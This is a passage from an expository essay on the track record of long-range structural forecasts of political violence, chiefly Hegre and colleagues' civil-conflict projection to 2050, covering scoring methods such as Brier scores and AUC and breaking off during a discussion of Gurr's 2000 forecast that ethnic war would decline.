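# How well long-range structural forecasts of political violence have performed, and what that implies for forecasts about advanced AI

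## What these forecasts predict and how they are scored

Conflict forecasting uses data or expert judgement to estimate where and when political violence will break out and how severe it will be. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, trace the quantitative study of war to Lewis Fry Richardson. His *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (1960) listed more than 300 wars between 1820 and 1949 but contained little prediction, presumably because he doubted that the necessary data or computing power would ever exist. Systematic forecasting of civil war and state collapse became established in the 1990s, when the US government set up what became the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers who estimate the risk of such crises worldwide. By about 2010, some researchers were publishing probabilities of conflict for individual countries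 decades ahead.

Enough time has passed to check many of these forecasts. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) projected civil conflict to the middle of the century, and more than fifteen years of that period are over. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts about nuclear proliferation over the next 25 years, and in the later round he also asked about border changes over the same span. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored their answers after the last of them came due in 2022. Forecasts about advanced AI often reach as far ahead, but most cannot be checked yet. Political violence is one of the few subjects on which long-range probabilities about whole societies have been checked against outcomes, so the record of those forecasts helps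 show how much weight AI forecasts deserve, to the extent that the two subjects are alike.

### Structural conditions and current events

A structural forecast uses slow-changing conditions of a society, such as income, age structure or regime type, rather than current events. The 2050 projection is a typical example, based mainly on population size, infant mortality, age structure, education, oil dependence, ethnic divisions and the condition of neighbouring countries. Other forecasts use event data, which record who did what to whom and when, such as rebels attacking an army post, a government arresting opposition leaders or the two sides meeting for talks. Software now extracts most of these data from press reports.

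Chiba and Gleditsch, in *The shape of things to come?*, point out that most measures of grievance, such as the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, hardly change from year to year. A model that relies on them therefore mainly identifies "structural risk", the potential for conflict, and gives little information about whether anyone is mobilising this month. When Chiba and Gleditsch added monthly event data to such a model, its forecasts improved, though modestly and not for every type of conflict. Models with the structural measures also did better than models with event data alone.

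Long-range conflict forecasts are nearly always structural because few other inputs are available at a horizon of decades (the horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to). A forecast for 2045 can use the United Nations' population projections for that year, but there are no news reports from it yet.

### Conflict, incidence and onset

Most of the forecasts use the definitions of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research programme that keeps the standard record of organised violence. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines a state-based conflict as a "contested incompatibility" over government or territory, in which armed force between two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict counts as a war if it causes at least 1,000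 such deaths in a year, and as minor if it causes fewer.

Near the threshold, similar levels of violence can be classified differently. Thirty deaths between June and September make a conflict year, but thirty deaths between November and February do not if they are split so that neither calendar year reaches 25. A government that fights two separate rebel groups, with twenty deaths in each fight, is not in conflict by this definition, while a government that fights one group with 25 deaths is. Some of a model's errors on small conflicts therefore result from the counting rules, and no knowledge of the country would have helped to avoid them.

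The definition also excludes much violence. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025. About 76,500 of them died in one-sided violence against civilians, including the massacres after the fall of El Fasher in Sudan, and another 14,500 died in fighting between non-state groups such as Mexican drug cartels. More than a third of the deaths were therefore outside the scope of forecasts of state-based conflict.

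Incidence means whether a country is in conflict in a given year, including conflicts that began earlier. Onset is the start of a conflict in a country that was free of it. Researchers have to decide how long a country must be free of conflict before renewed fighting counts as an onset. The *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) gives six thresholds, from one year to twenty. The dataset also has separate versions that differ in whether a country already at war is considered at risk of further onsets. Forecasts of "onset" in two studies may therefore be scored against different lists of events.

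Incidence is much easier to predict than onset, because both fighting and peace tend to continue from one year to the next. Suppose that 15 of 100 countries are in conflict this year, and that next year three of these conflicts end while three other countries enter conflict. A forecast that copies this year's list will be right about 94 countries and will include 12 of the 15 in conflict next year, but none of the three new ones.

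Research models have this problem too. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) describes conflict as a "sticky" process, in which models that predict little or no change score best on both incidence and the number of deaths. This is partly because of how researchers tune their models. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains that a model tuned to minimise average error is unlikely to predict any onsets, because correctly predicting such a rare event reduces the error by less than false alarms increase it. *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes a decade of great progress in predicting when conflict or peace will continue, but reports that sophisticated models still fail to predict sudden changes. Structural models designed to predict onset have also had limited success. Chiba and Gleditsch report that an earlier model of inequality between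 ethnic groups identified 8 of the 26 civil conflicts that began between 2000 and 2009, while a conventional model identified 4.

### Two kinds of test

Any sufficiently flexible model can reproduce the data used to estimate it, so a serious test needs other data. In an out-of-sample test, researchers fit the model without some of the observations and then check how well it predicts them. Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues ran such a test before publishing their projection. They estimated the model on data from 1970 to 2000 and compared its predictions with conflict in 2007 to 2009.

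But the withheld years had already happened when they built the model. A researcher who tries twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on the withheld years has used those years to choose the model. Ward and colleagues call this "second-order overfitting" and consider it especially likely where there are few cases, many variables and short time series, conditions that are common in the study of civil war. They conclude that a test is most convincing when the data did not yet exist during the modelling.

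A true-future test meets that condition, since it uses only events that happened after the forecast was published. Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, ran one by comparing nine years of the 2050 projection with what had happened. Hegre, Nygård and colleagues (2017), in *Introduction*, reserve "forecasting" for outcomes that have not yet occurred and use "prediction" for known outcomes as well. Many authors do not follow this distinction, and the accurate "predictions" an article reports may never have been tested on events after its publication. True-future tests of long-range forecasts are scarce because they take so long.

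### The Brier score

The most common measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% probability scores 0.25 whatever happens.

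With rare events nearly everyone looks good on this scale. If 2% of countries experience an onset in a year, a forecaster who gives zero to every country scores 0.02, close to perfect, without knowing anything about any of them. It helps to split the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration + uncertainty − resolution

If forecasts are grouped by their stated probability, the calibration term is the squared gap between that probability and the share of cases in the group where the event happened, averaged over all forecasts. Zero is perfect. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the frequency of the event among comparable cases. It measures how hard the questions were and does not depend on the forecaster. Resolution is the average squared gap between the event's frequency in each group and the base rate. It rises as the forecasts separate cases where the event happens from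 those where it does not, and so measures knowledge beyond the base rate.

Suppose 10 of 100 countries will be in conflict. A forecaster who gives every country a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the score equals the uncertainty, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A better-informed forecaster gives 20 countries a 40% chance, and eight of them end up in conflict; the other 80 get 2.5%, and two of them do. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but their resolution of 0.0225 lowers the score to 0.0675. If the second forecaster had instead given those 20 countries 60%, the calibration error would have added 0.008, for a score of 0.0755, which is still better than the 0.09 from giving every country the base rate.

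The Brier score adds little penalty for extreme confidence. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.90 and one who gave it 0.04% scores 0.999, although the second probability is more than a hundred times smaller. Tetlock and colleagues also report the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. It is about 3.0 for the 5% forecast and 7.8 for the 0.04% forecast. The penalty for giving zero to an event that happens would be infinite, so they treated zeros as 1%.

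### AUC and false alarms

Many studies of conflict report another number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a model gives five countries risks of 30%, 10%, 8%, 5% and 1%, and conflict breaks out in the countries with 30% and 8%. There are six ways to pair a country that had a conflict with one that did not, and the model ranks five of these pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

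The AUC depends only on how the forecasts rank the countries. If every probability in the example were ten times smaller, the AUC would be the same, but the forecasts would be badly calibrated. The AUC also depends on which countries are included. Adding five peaceful countries like Iceland, each with a forecast risk of 0.1%, would give the model 15 of 16 pairs right and an AUC of 0.94, though it would know no more about the difficult cases. Tetlock and colleagues were aware of this problem when they wrote their questions. Nobody needed special insight to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to acquire nuclear weapons, so they restricted their lists to countries where the event was at least conceivable.

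A model can also have a high AUC when most of its alarms are false. If the onset rate is 2%, 20 of every 1,000 country-years contain an onset and 980 do not. A model that flags 80% of the onsets and 10% of the rest produces 16 hits and 98 false alarms. If it only sorts country-years into flagged and unflagged, its AUC is 0.85, but about six in seven of its warnings are wrong. Peaceful country-years are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than hits.

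Ward and colleagues found considerably worse performance in a real case. They took a celebrated statistical model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin, whose predictors include income, population, mountainous terrain and oil exports, and used it to forecast the years 2000 to 2009. There were 40 onsets in 1,310 country-years. When any probability of 10% or more counted as an alarm, the model caught 15 onsets and raised 245 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 5% caught nine more onsets but added 250 false alarms. The Brier score of 0.03 looks excellent only because onsets are rare, and forecasting the 3% base rate for every country-year would have given the same score to two decimals. The AUC was 0.65. Ward and colleagues stress that Fearon and Laitin meant to explain civil war, not forecast it. Many later forecasters nonetheless used the same kind of predictors.

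By contrast, Ward and colleagues' own model, which combined structural conditions with news events month by month, reached an AUC of 0.98 on data withheld from the fitting. Chiba and Gleditsch object that it appears to predict the monthly incidence of conflict rather than its onset, so much of its success may come from conflicts that were already under way. The published figures support this objection. At a threshold of 50%, the model identified 199 of 286 months of conflict. Ward and colleagues list four onsets in the same period, and the model put all of them well below that threshold. It gave Senegal a probability of 26% and Nigeria 11%. Libya and Syria were both below 0.05% in the months of 2011 when their conflicts began.

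### Risk over many years

Long-range forecasts often concern cumulative risk, the probability that an event happens at least once within a period. If the probability is p in each year, and the years are independent of one another, the cumulative risk over T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

A risk of 1% a year thus becomes 22% over 25 years and 63% over 100 years. People are bad at judging this intuitively. Tetlock and colleagues describe one shortcut that overstates the risk by adding up the yearly figures, which gives 100% for the century. Another understates it by averaging them, which gives 1% for the century.

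The formula assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant, but for most questions about war it is neither. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is still 1%, but the cumulative risk over a century is 43%, rather than the 63% implied by a known, constant 1% risk. Uncertainty about the yearly risk matters more over longer horizons.

A probability also has to cover the same period as the outcome used to test it. In their check of the Fearon and Laitin model, Ward and colleagues let each country's risk accumulate until an onset occurred, but compared the accumulated figure with onsets in single years. Nigeria's figure, for example, grew from 15% in 2000 to 54% in 2004. This mismatch must have inflated the number of false alarms, and it helps explain why the probabilities added up to about 81 onsets when 40 occurred. It does not explain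 why the model ranked countries poorly in 2000 (AUC 0.59), because that was the first year and no risk had carried over from earlier years.

### What a forecast has to beat

A score means little without a benchmark. One benchmark is the base rate, which gives every case the same probability. Another is the persistence forecast, which assumes that the present state will continue. For onset, persistence predicts no new conflicts. For incidence, it repeats the current list of conflicts, which is hard to beat over short horizons. In the example of 100 countries with 15 conflicts, the base rate has a Brier score of 0.13 and persistence has a score of 0.06. A model that scored 0.08 would be much better than the base rate but worse than persistence. Persistence should become easier to beat as the horizon lengthens and old conflicts end.

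Forecasters don't know the base rate for the period they are predicting, so they have to estimate it from the past. Tetlock and colleagues gave their benchmark the frequencies that actually occurred in the years after the forecasts, which no expert could have known in 1988 or 1997. They rightly call beating such a benchmark a nontrivial achievement. A benchmark based on past data is easier to beat but more realistic.

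### Which countries, when, and how much

A forecast of political violence can be right about which countries are at risk but wrong about when violence will start, or right about both but wrong about how much violence there will be worldwide. A single score tends not to show which of these the forecast got right.

Structural conditions are best suited to predicting which countries will have political violence, because they differ greatly between countries such as Norway and Niger but change little within a country from year to year. Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021) say in *Can We Predict Civil War?* that the 2050 projection separates countries with and without civil war well, though it often shows that a war will occur but not when. The projection missed the wars that followed the Arab uprisings in Libya and Syria.

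More detailed data do not remove the difficulty of predicting timing. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Blattman, Dube and colleagues, 2019) used hundreds of risk factors to try to predict local violence a year ahead in small districts of Colombia and Indonesia, two countries with unusually rich records. Its models reliably located the persistent hot spots. The best predictors tended to be things that change slowly or never, such as rugged terrain in Colombia and religious and ethnic diversity in Indonesia. Adding rainfall, commodity prices, elections and natural disasters helped little, and the models were poor at identifying where violence was about to rise above its usual level. The paper leaves open whether longer data series would fix this or whether outbreaks are largely a matter of chance.

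A model can rank countries perfectly by risk and still get the total amount of violence wrong. If every country turned out to be twice as dangerous as forecast, the AUC would not change. The projection to 2050 was that the share of countries in internal conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7%. However, Uppsala University counted 65 state-based conflicts worldwide in 2025, the most in a series that begins in 1946. The two figures measure slightly different things, since one country can have several conflicts and eight of the 65 were between states.

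Deaths are harder to forecast than the number of conflicts, because a few conflicts cause most of the deaths. In 2025, 13 of the 65 conflicts reached the level of war, and one of these, between Russia and Ukraine, caused about 62% of all battle deaths. A forecaster who predicted the other 64 conflicts exactly but missed that one would have failed to predict most of the deaths.

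## The projection of civil conflict to 2050

In 2009, a group led by the political scientist Håvard Hegre, at the University of Oslo and PRIO, built the statistical model behind the 2050 projection. In 2011 the group released forecasts for every country and year, and the journal article followed in 2013. The forecasts rank countries by their risk of internal conflict and project a decline in the share of the world in conflict by 2050. The ranking has held up fairly well. The worldwide decline, which attracted most of the press coverage, has not happened so far.

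### Moves between peace and conflict

The model puts every country in one of three states each year: no conflict, minor conflict or major conflict, the level that Uppsala calls war. It then estimates the chance that the country will be in each state a year later. Shallcross (2016), in *A Logistic Regression and Markov Chain Model*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, reproduces the moves that Hegre's group counted among 169 countries between 1970 and 2009:

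| State in one year | No conflict a year later | Minor conflict a year later | Major conflict a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 96.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Minor conflict | 20.7% | 68.9% | 10.3% |
| Major conflict | 7.0% | 20.5% | 72.4% |

Peace and conflict both tend to last. Conflict followed only 179 of the 5,295 peaceful country-years, or 3.4%, and peace followed 169 of the 1,039 country-years of conflict, or 16%. Countries went straight from peace to major conflict only 23 times in four decades.

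These are averages, and the model's job is to work out how the chances differ between countries. It uses a multinomial logit, a standard method for outcomes with more than two categories. For each country and year it computes one score for minor conflict, s₁, and another for major conflict, s₂. Each score is a weighted sum of the country's characteristics. The probabilities are then

P(minor) = e^s₁ / (1 + e^s₁ + e^s₂)

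P(major) = e^s₂ / (1 + e^s₁ + e^s₂)

and the remainder is the probability of peace. Scores of −3.5 and −5.4, for example, give 2.9% and 0.4%, the averages for a country at peace. If better schooling lowered both scores by 0.7, both risks would fall by about half.

The weights come from the 1970–2009 data. A country's state in the previous year is one of the characteristics, and the model also combines it with the others, so that a characteristic can affect a country at peace differently from one at war. For instance, poverty might make conflicts more likely to start without making them last longer.

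### What goes into the model

The model uses infant mortality, one of its main predictors, as a proxy for poverty, and whether one group is dominant as its measure of ethnic divisions. It also includes a country's past conflicts and which of nine world regions the country belongs to. Two countries count as neighbours if their territories are less than 100 kilometres apart at their closest points.

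Hegre explained the reasoning in *Our world*, an Uppsala University article (Hulth 2014). Rebels find recruits easily in a poor country, and its elite has less to lose economically from a war. More than half of the conflicts in 2012 were in the poorest quarter of countries. Conflict also leaves a country more vulnerable to further conflict. Hegre said that five years after a conflict, the risk of a new one is five times what it was before the first.

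To forecast conflict in 2040, the model needs the infant mortality and education levels of 2040. It takes them from the United Nations' population projections and the education projections of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. PRIO's *Conflict Prediction*, the project's web page, notes that authoritative projections of these variables extend to 2050. Hegre told Hulth that the model ought to include democratisation too, but that this would require predicting regime changes decades ahead. The model therefore had no direct way to represent an uprising against a dictator.

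### The simulation

The researchers cannot simply put the 2050 figures into the formula, because the risk in 2050 depends partly on which countries have had conflicts in the meantime. They simulate the intervening years instead. In outline, the program works as follows:

1. It starts from the conflicts actually under way and draws a set of weights at random from the range that the historical data allow.
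2. It calculates each country's chances of peace, minor conflict and major conflict in the next year.
3. It draws each country's state at random according to those chances.
4. It updates every country's conflict history and its neighbours' conflicts, and brings in the next year's population, education and infant mortality.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches 2050.

Each run of the program produces one possible history of the world. According to the University of Oslo's *A more peaceful world awaits*, the program has to run 18,000 times. A country's forecast probability of conflict in a given year is the share of runs in which it is in conflict that year.

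If the program draws a war in one country during a run, the risk of war in neighbouring countries rises the next year, and the country itself remains more likely to return to war after the first one ends. Each year of peace lowers a country's risk for the next year.

But every run uses the same development figures, no matter how much fighting it contains, so a simulated war does not close schools or raise infant mortality. Nygård and colleagues acknowledge that real wars destroy health systems, deepen poverty and deprive children of education. Leaving out these effects probably made the projected future somewhat too peaceful, although the UN and IIASA figures may already allow for some of the damage that wars usually do.

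### Why a small change in onset can halve the number of conflicts

A simpler model with two states, peace and conflict, shows where the projected decline comes from. Suppose that each year 3% of the countries at peace enter conflict and 17% of the countries in conflict return to peace. The share of countries in conflict settles where the two flows are equal:

long-run share = onset rate / (onset rate + ending rate) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.17) = 15%

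If the onset rate falls to about 1.3% and the ending rate stays the same, the long-run share is 0.013 / 0.183, or 7%. To get the same result from shorter conflicts alone, the ending rate would have to rise from 17% to about 40%.

In a world of 169 countries, having 15% in conflict means about 25 countries, with roughly four conflicts starting and four ending each year. At 7%, about 12 countries are in conflict and two conflicts start each year. Conflict therefore halves if there are about two fewer outbreaks a year worldwide for decades. An error of the same size in the other direction matters just as much, since an onset rate of 4% would put 19% of countries in conflict.

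The adjustment is also quick, with the gap between the current share and the long-run share shrinking by nearly a fifth each year. If the onset rate had dropped to 1.3% in 2010, the share would have been close to 7% by 2025. The actual projection falls more slowly because education and infant mortality improve gradually.

The actual rates for 1970–2009, 3.4% and 16%, imply a long-run share of 17%, slightly above the 2009 level. If those rates continued, the share would not decline. The forecast decline depends on development continuing to lower the risk, helped by the longer periods of peace that follow.

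Shallcross made a ten-year forecast with a similar model of yearly moves but held regional conditions constant. It predicted that the number of countries in violent conflict would stay roughly stable until 2024 and then rise from 84 to 95, out of 182. These counts are much higher than Hegre's because Shallcross used a broader definition of conflict, from the Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research.

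### The forecast and the evidence for it

Hegre and colleagues expected the share of countries in civil conflict to fall from 15% to 7%, with a particularly strong decline in Western Asia and North Africa and a less clear one in sub-Saharan Africa. The remaining conflicts would increasingly be in East, Central and Southern Africa and in East and South Asia. Hulth reports that by 2050 only 1% of countries, or two, would have conflicts that kill 1,000 or more people a year. According to PRIO, the projections showed a clear decline even under pessimistic assumptions about development.

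The evidence offered at the time was the out-of-sample test on 2007 to 2009, in which the model had an AUC of 0.937. When a probability above 30% counted as a prediction of conflict, the model caught 79% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the peaceful cases. With a threshold of 50%, it caught 63% and wrongly flagged 3.0%. According to the University of Oslo article, the model gave 20 countries a probability of conflict above 50% for 2009, and 16 of them were in conflict that year.

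These are good results for forecasts seven to nine years ahead, but they slightly overstate the model's accuracy. PRIO's project page describes the final specification as the result of "extensive testing and out-of-sample validation", which suggests that the withheld years helped the researchers choose the model, the second-order overfitting that Ward and colleagues warned about. The test is also much stronger evidence about how well the model ranks countries than about how well it predicts the worldwide trend. Three consecutive years contain hundreds of observations of individual countries but very little information on whether the world will become more peaceful over four decades.

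The forecast for 2050 had already changed before the article came out. Hegre said in the University of Oslo article that before the Arab uprisings the group had expected 5% of countries to be in conflict in 2050, and that the figure had since risen to 7%. He explained that the wars in the Middle East had weakened the link between development and peace. *Will 2050 be the year the world finally gives peace a chance?*, Howden's report in the British newspaper *The Independent*, also reports that the researchers had to adjust their model after the Arab Spring.

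The revision is reasonably well documented, but its cause is less clear. The journal article gives the 7% figure for a model estimated on data that end in 2009, before the uprisings began. Other changes between versions may have contributed. The forecast rose from eight or nine countries to twelve within a few years, which is a large change for a forecast of the distant future. In the two-state example, this corresponds to a rise in the yearly onset rate from 0.9% to 1.3%, which would be hard to detect in a decade of data.

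### How the forecasts for 2010–2018 turned out

Hegre and Nygård, two of the original researchers, returned to the forecasts with Peder Landsverk in 2021 and compared them with the conflicts of 2010 to 2018. (Strictly speaking, 2010 was over by the time the forecasts appeared, but the model had used no data from it.) Outside researchers have since re-tested a simplified version of the model. The results that Nygård and colleagues report can be set beside those of the earlier test:

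| | Withheld data, 2007–2009 | Later events, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts caught at the 30% threshold | 79% | nearly 70% |
| False positives at the 30% threshold | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Conflicts caught at the 50% threshold | 63% | 30% |
| False positives at the 50% threshold | 3.0% | 0.6% |

At the 50% threshold, the model correctly predicted less than half as many conflicts as before, but false positives fell even more steeply. Both changes are what one would expect if the model still distinguished dangerous countries from safe ones but its probabilities were too low.

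A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that 150 of every 1,000 country-years contained a conflict and that the false-positive figures are shares of the peaceful country-years. Subtracting the cases above the 50% threshold from those above the 30% threshold leaves the cases with a forecast between 30% and 50%. In the earlier test there were about 71 of these per 1,000 country-years, and 24 of them, or 34%, were conflicts, which is good calibration. In 2010–2018 there were about 85, and about 60 of them, or roughly 70%, were conflicts, although the forecasts had given them a probability of only 30% to 50%.

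The low false-positive rate is still an achievement. On the same assumptions, nearly four in five of the country-years flagged at the 30% threshold had a conflict. Forecasts of onset, such as those Ward and colleagues obtained from the Fearon and Laitin model, produced far more false alarms than hits. However, Hegre's group had an easier task because it forecast incidence, so correctly predicting that an existing conflict would continue counted as a hit.

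It is hard to say how much of the model's success a persistence forecast, which repeats the 2009 list of conflicts for the next nine years, would have matched. In the two-state example, where all countries have the same risks, such a forecast would catch about 48% of the conflict years, with 9% false positives. The actual 2009 list would have done better, because real countries differ and those with long insurgencies tend to stay on the list. The model gave the highest risk for the next few years to India, Ethiopia, the Philippines, Uganda and Burma. All five already had armed conflicts, and a forecaster without a model could have named most of them.

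Some of the successes required more than persistence. Nygård and colleagues point to Burkina Faso, which had a conflict in 2015, and to Sri Lanka, where the fighting ended. The Sri Lankan army defeated the Tamil Tigers in May 2009, but 2009 still counted as a year of conflict, so the model had to forecast peace for a country that was at war in its data. The model also identified most of the minor conflicts that would grow to more than 1,000 deaths a year, including those in Niger and the Central African Republic. In their 2021 evaluation, Hegre and colleagues found that the model predicted major conflict better than low-level conflict. The 25-death threshold may partly explain this.

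The researchers consider the failures in Libya and Syria unsurprising, since the model contained no measure of political upheaval. But its forecasts for the same countries were still wrong after the fighting had started. The University of Oslo article lists seven conflicts of 2011 that, according to the simulations, would probably end within five years: Libya, Tajikistan, Syria, Senegal, Ivory Coast, Mauritania and Iraq. The smaller conflicts in Ivory Coast and Mauritania did end, but Syria, Iraq and Libya were all at war five years later. It was reasonable for the model to predict peace in fairly developed countries with little recent civil war, and Libya and Syria would have fitted that description well in 2010.

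The projection was also generally poor at predicting when conflicts would occur, as structural forecasts usually are. For example, Nygård and colleagues report that for every year from 2010, it gave the United States a chance of around 10% of being in conflict. That figure includes conflicts continuing from earlier years, so the chance of a new one starting is lower, at about 2% a year if conflicts end at the 17% rate of the two-state example. One peaceful decade in one country cannot show whether such a figure is too high.

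Hegre and his colleagues concluded that the forecasts were "meaningful and reasonably accurate". They argue that the results show researchers knew enough in 2009 to predict many civil wars years ahead, and that such forecasts are good enough to help prevent them. Their figures support this for the ranking of countries. They also report that the model missed some important regional shifts. Those shifts matter more than the ranking for the projection to 2050.

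### The world in 2025

By 2025, 16 of the 41 years between 2009 and 2050 had passed. The projection covers only the share of countries with an internal conflict. Uppsala University's record count of 65 state-based conflicts therefore overstates the projection's failure, though it seems to be the clearest evidence against it.

Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. The model never covered such conflicts, which had long been rare; as PRIO's Siri Aas Rustad says, civil wars dominated for decades. Many of the other 57 were in countries with more than one conflict. The number of conflicts rose from 61 in 2024 to a record 65 in 2025, but the number of countries with state-based conflict fell from 36 (Rustad 2025, *Conflict Trends*) to 35 (Rustad 2026, *Conflict trends*). *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses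 a different definition and also found a slight fall, from 50 states to 49.

The 35 countries with a conflict in 2025 are 21% of the projection's 169 countries, but some of them may have fought only another state. Eight conflicts that year were between states. They involved at most 15 countries, because Israel was in two of them, and Israel, India, Pakistan and Syria also fought armed groups at home. That leaves at most 11 countries without an internal conflict, so between 24 and 35 countries had one, or 14% to 21%. The true figure is probably well above the minimum, because other parties to the interstate conflicts, such as Thailand and Afghanistan, also have long-running insurgencies. In 2024, 36 countries had a conflict. The four interstate conflicts that year involved at most eight countries, so at least 28 countries, or 17%, had an internal conflict.

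The 7% is for 2050, so the 2025 count should be compared with the level projected for 2025. A straight line between the two endpoints gives about 12% for that year, or 20 countries, and a constant percentage rate of decline gives 11%. Either way, at least four more countries than projected had internal conflicts in 2025, and at least eight more in 2024. The comparison is not exact because the list of countries has changed slightly (South Sudan became independent in 2011), but one or two new states cannot account for a gap this large.

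The projection also got the direction wrong. About 25 countries had internal conflicts in 2009, and at least 28 did in 2024. Two forecasts that require no model would have come closer to the worldwide level of conflict in 2024. One assumes that the share of countries in conflict stays at its 2009 level of 15%, and the other uses the 1970–2009 average of 17%.

The regional forecast was least accurate for Western Asia and North Africa, where it predicted a particularly strong decline in conflict. The Middle East instead had the largest relative increase in state-based conflicts of any region in the six years to 2019, according to PRIO's *Conflict Trends in the Middle East, 1989–2019*. Sharing4Good's *Conflicts between states highest level since World War II*, citing PRIO's findings, reports that the region had more such conflicts in 2025 than ever before. The forecast that conflict would remain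 common in Africa and Asia was more accurate. Science Norway reports 28 state-based conflicts in Africa in 2024, nearly twice as many as ten years before, and 17 in Asia. These figures count conflicts and include those between states, so they show the direction of change better than its size.

Severe conflicts have not become rarer either. Hegre said around 2012 that conflicts as violent as Syria's were "becoming increasingly rare", but 2025 had 13 wars, the most in any year since 1992. At least one of them, between Russia and Ukraine, was outside the projection's scope.

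### Whether the decline may only be late

The projection can still come true. It is an average over thousands of simulated histories, and many of those must contain bad decades. Large declines have also happened before. According to the University of Oslo, the share of countries in conflict fell from almost one in four in 1992 to one in six in 2009, a drop of about eight percentage points in 17 years. If the share fell at a similar pace from 2025, it would be near 7% by 2050.

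The researchers took roughly this view when conflict began to rise. PRIO's *Trends in Armed Conflict, 1946–2014* acknowledged that conflicts and deaths had increased since 2013, but held that the long-term trends behind the decline of war were continuing. In *Peace on Earth?*, Hegre and Nygård (2014) expected the decline to continue for another 40 to 90 years and thought climate change or geopolitical shifts were unlikely to alter it dramatically.

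A decade later, this defence is harder to maintain. Wrong inputs are an unlikely explanation, because infant mortality kept falling and education kept spreading, and the model predicted a clear decline in conflict even under pessimistic assumptions about both. The remaining explanations are that development reduces conflict less than the 1970–2009 data suggested, or that something outside the model has increased conflict. The first would undermine the forecast for 2050. The second might not if the disturbance is temporary, but the model cannot show how long it will last. Worldwide totals are also sensitive to shocks that affect many countries at once, as the Arab uprisings did.

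Shallcross had advised reading the long-term estimates as a guide to global trends, and to a lesser extent regional ones, rather than as predictions for particular countries. This common advice about long-range forecasts assumes that errors about single countries will cancel out in the total. Here they did not, because the probabilities were too low in many places at once. The ranking of countries stayed largely intact, but the total was too low.

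### Later projections

*Forecasting Civil Conflict along the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Hegre, Buhaug and colleagues, 2016) forecast the yearly incidence of conflict from 2014 to 2100 under each of the five pathways, which are scenarios climate researchers use for how societies might develop. Conflict was projected to fall most in the scenarios with high investment in broad social development, and the effect was strongest in the least developed countries. A sustainable growth scenario was as favourable to peace as a conventional growth one.

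*Projecting armed conflict risk in Africa towards 2050 along the SSP-RCP scenarios* (Hoch, de Bruin and colleagues, 2021) uses machine learning to project risk for areas within African countries, and combines three of the social scenarios with three for greenhouse gases. *The 'conflict trap' reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways* (Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues, 2023) addresses one of the gaps in the 2013 model by simulating conflict and economic growth together, so that war makes a country poorer and poverty makes further war more likely.

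Scenarios present such uncertain inputs more openly, but they are harder to check. The 2013 article gave one central figure for 2050, and anyone can compare the path towards it with the yearly Uppsala data. To score a set of five projections, a reader must first identify which scenario the world followed, and the real path may lie between two scenarios. If conflict turns out higher than projected, the error may come from the choice of scenario or from the model's estimate of how development affects conflict.

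## Other forecasts made a decade or more ahead: ethnic war, climate and Western unrest

The 2050 projection gives a probability for every country and year, which makes it easy to check. Most other long-range forecasts of political violence are less specific, including three of the best known. The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr argued in 2000 that ethnic war would keep declining. Marshall Burke and his co-authors projected in 2009 that warming would sharply increase civil war in Africa by 2030. Peter Turchin, who studies long cycles in history, forecast in 2010 that the United States and Western Europe would become less stable. In all three cases, events moved in the predicted direction for at least some years, but it is much less clear that they did so for the reasons given.

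### Gurr's forecast that ethnic war would decline

After Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union broke up, many commentators expected ethnic violence to spread. The journalist Robert Kaplan wrote in 1994 of a "coming anarchy", and Gurr himself had described spreading ethnic violence in a 1993 book. By the time he published *Peoples Versus States* (2000), his study of 275 politically active ethnic groups, he had found a pronounced decline. He made the forecast in *A New Way to Manage Nationalist Passions*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

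The number of ethnic groups using violence had fallen only modestly during the 1990s, from 115 to 95. But in early 1999, 23 of the 59 armed conflicts Gurr tracked were becoming less intense, and only seven were getting worse. He counted 18 wars of self-determination, in which a group fights for autonomy or its own state. That was half the number in 1993 and the fewest since the early 1970s.

He attributed the decline to governments treating minorities better. Discrimination had eased for more than a third of the groups between 1990 and 1998, and 16 separatist wars had ended in negotiated agreements during the decade. Governments had learned that granting autonomy was less damaging than fighting an endless insurgency, and Western democracies, the United Nations and regional organisations were pressing them to settle.

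He expected fewer groups to be ready to rebel in the 2000s because new protest campaigns had fallen from ten a year in the late 1980s to four a year since 1995. Ethnic rebellions usually followed about ten years of nonviolent political action.

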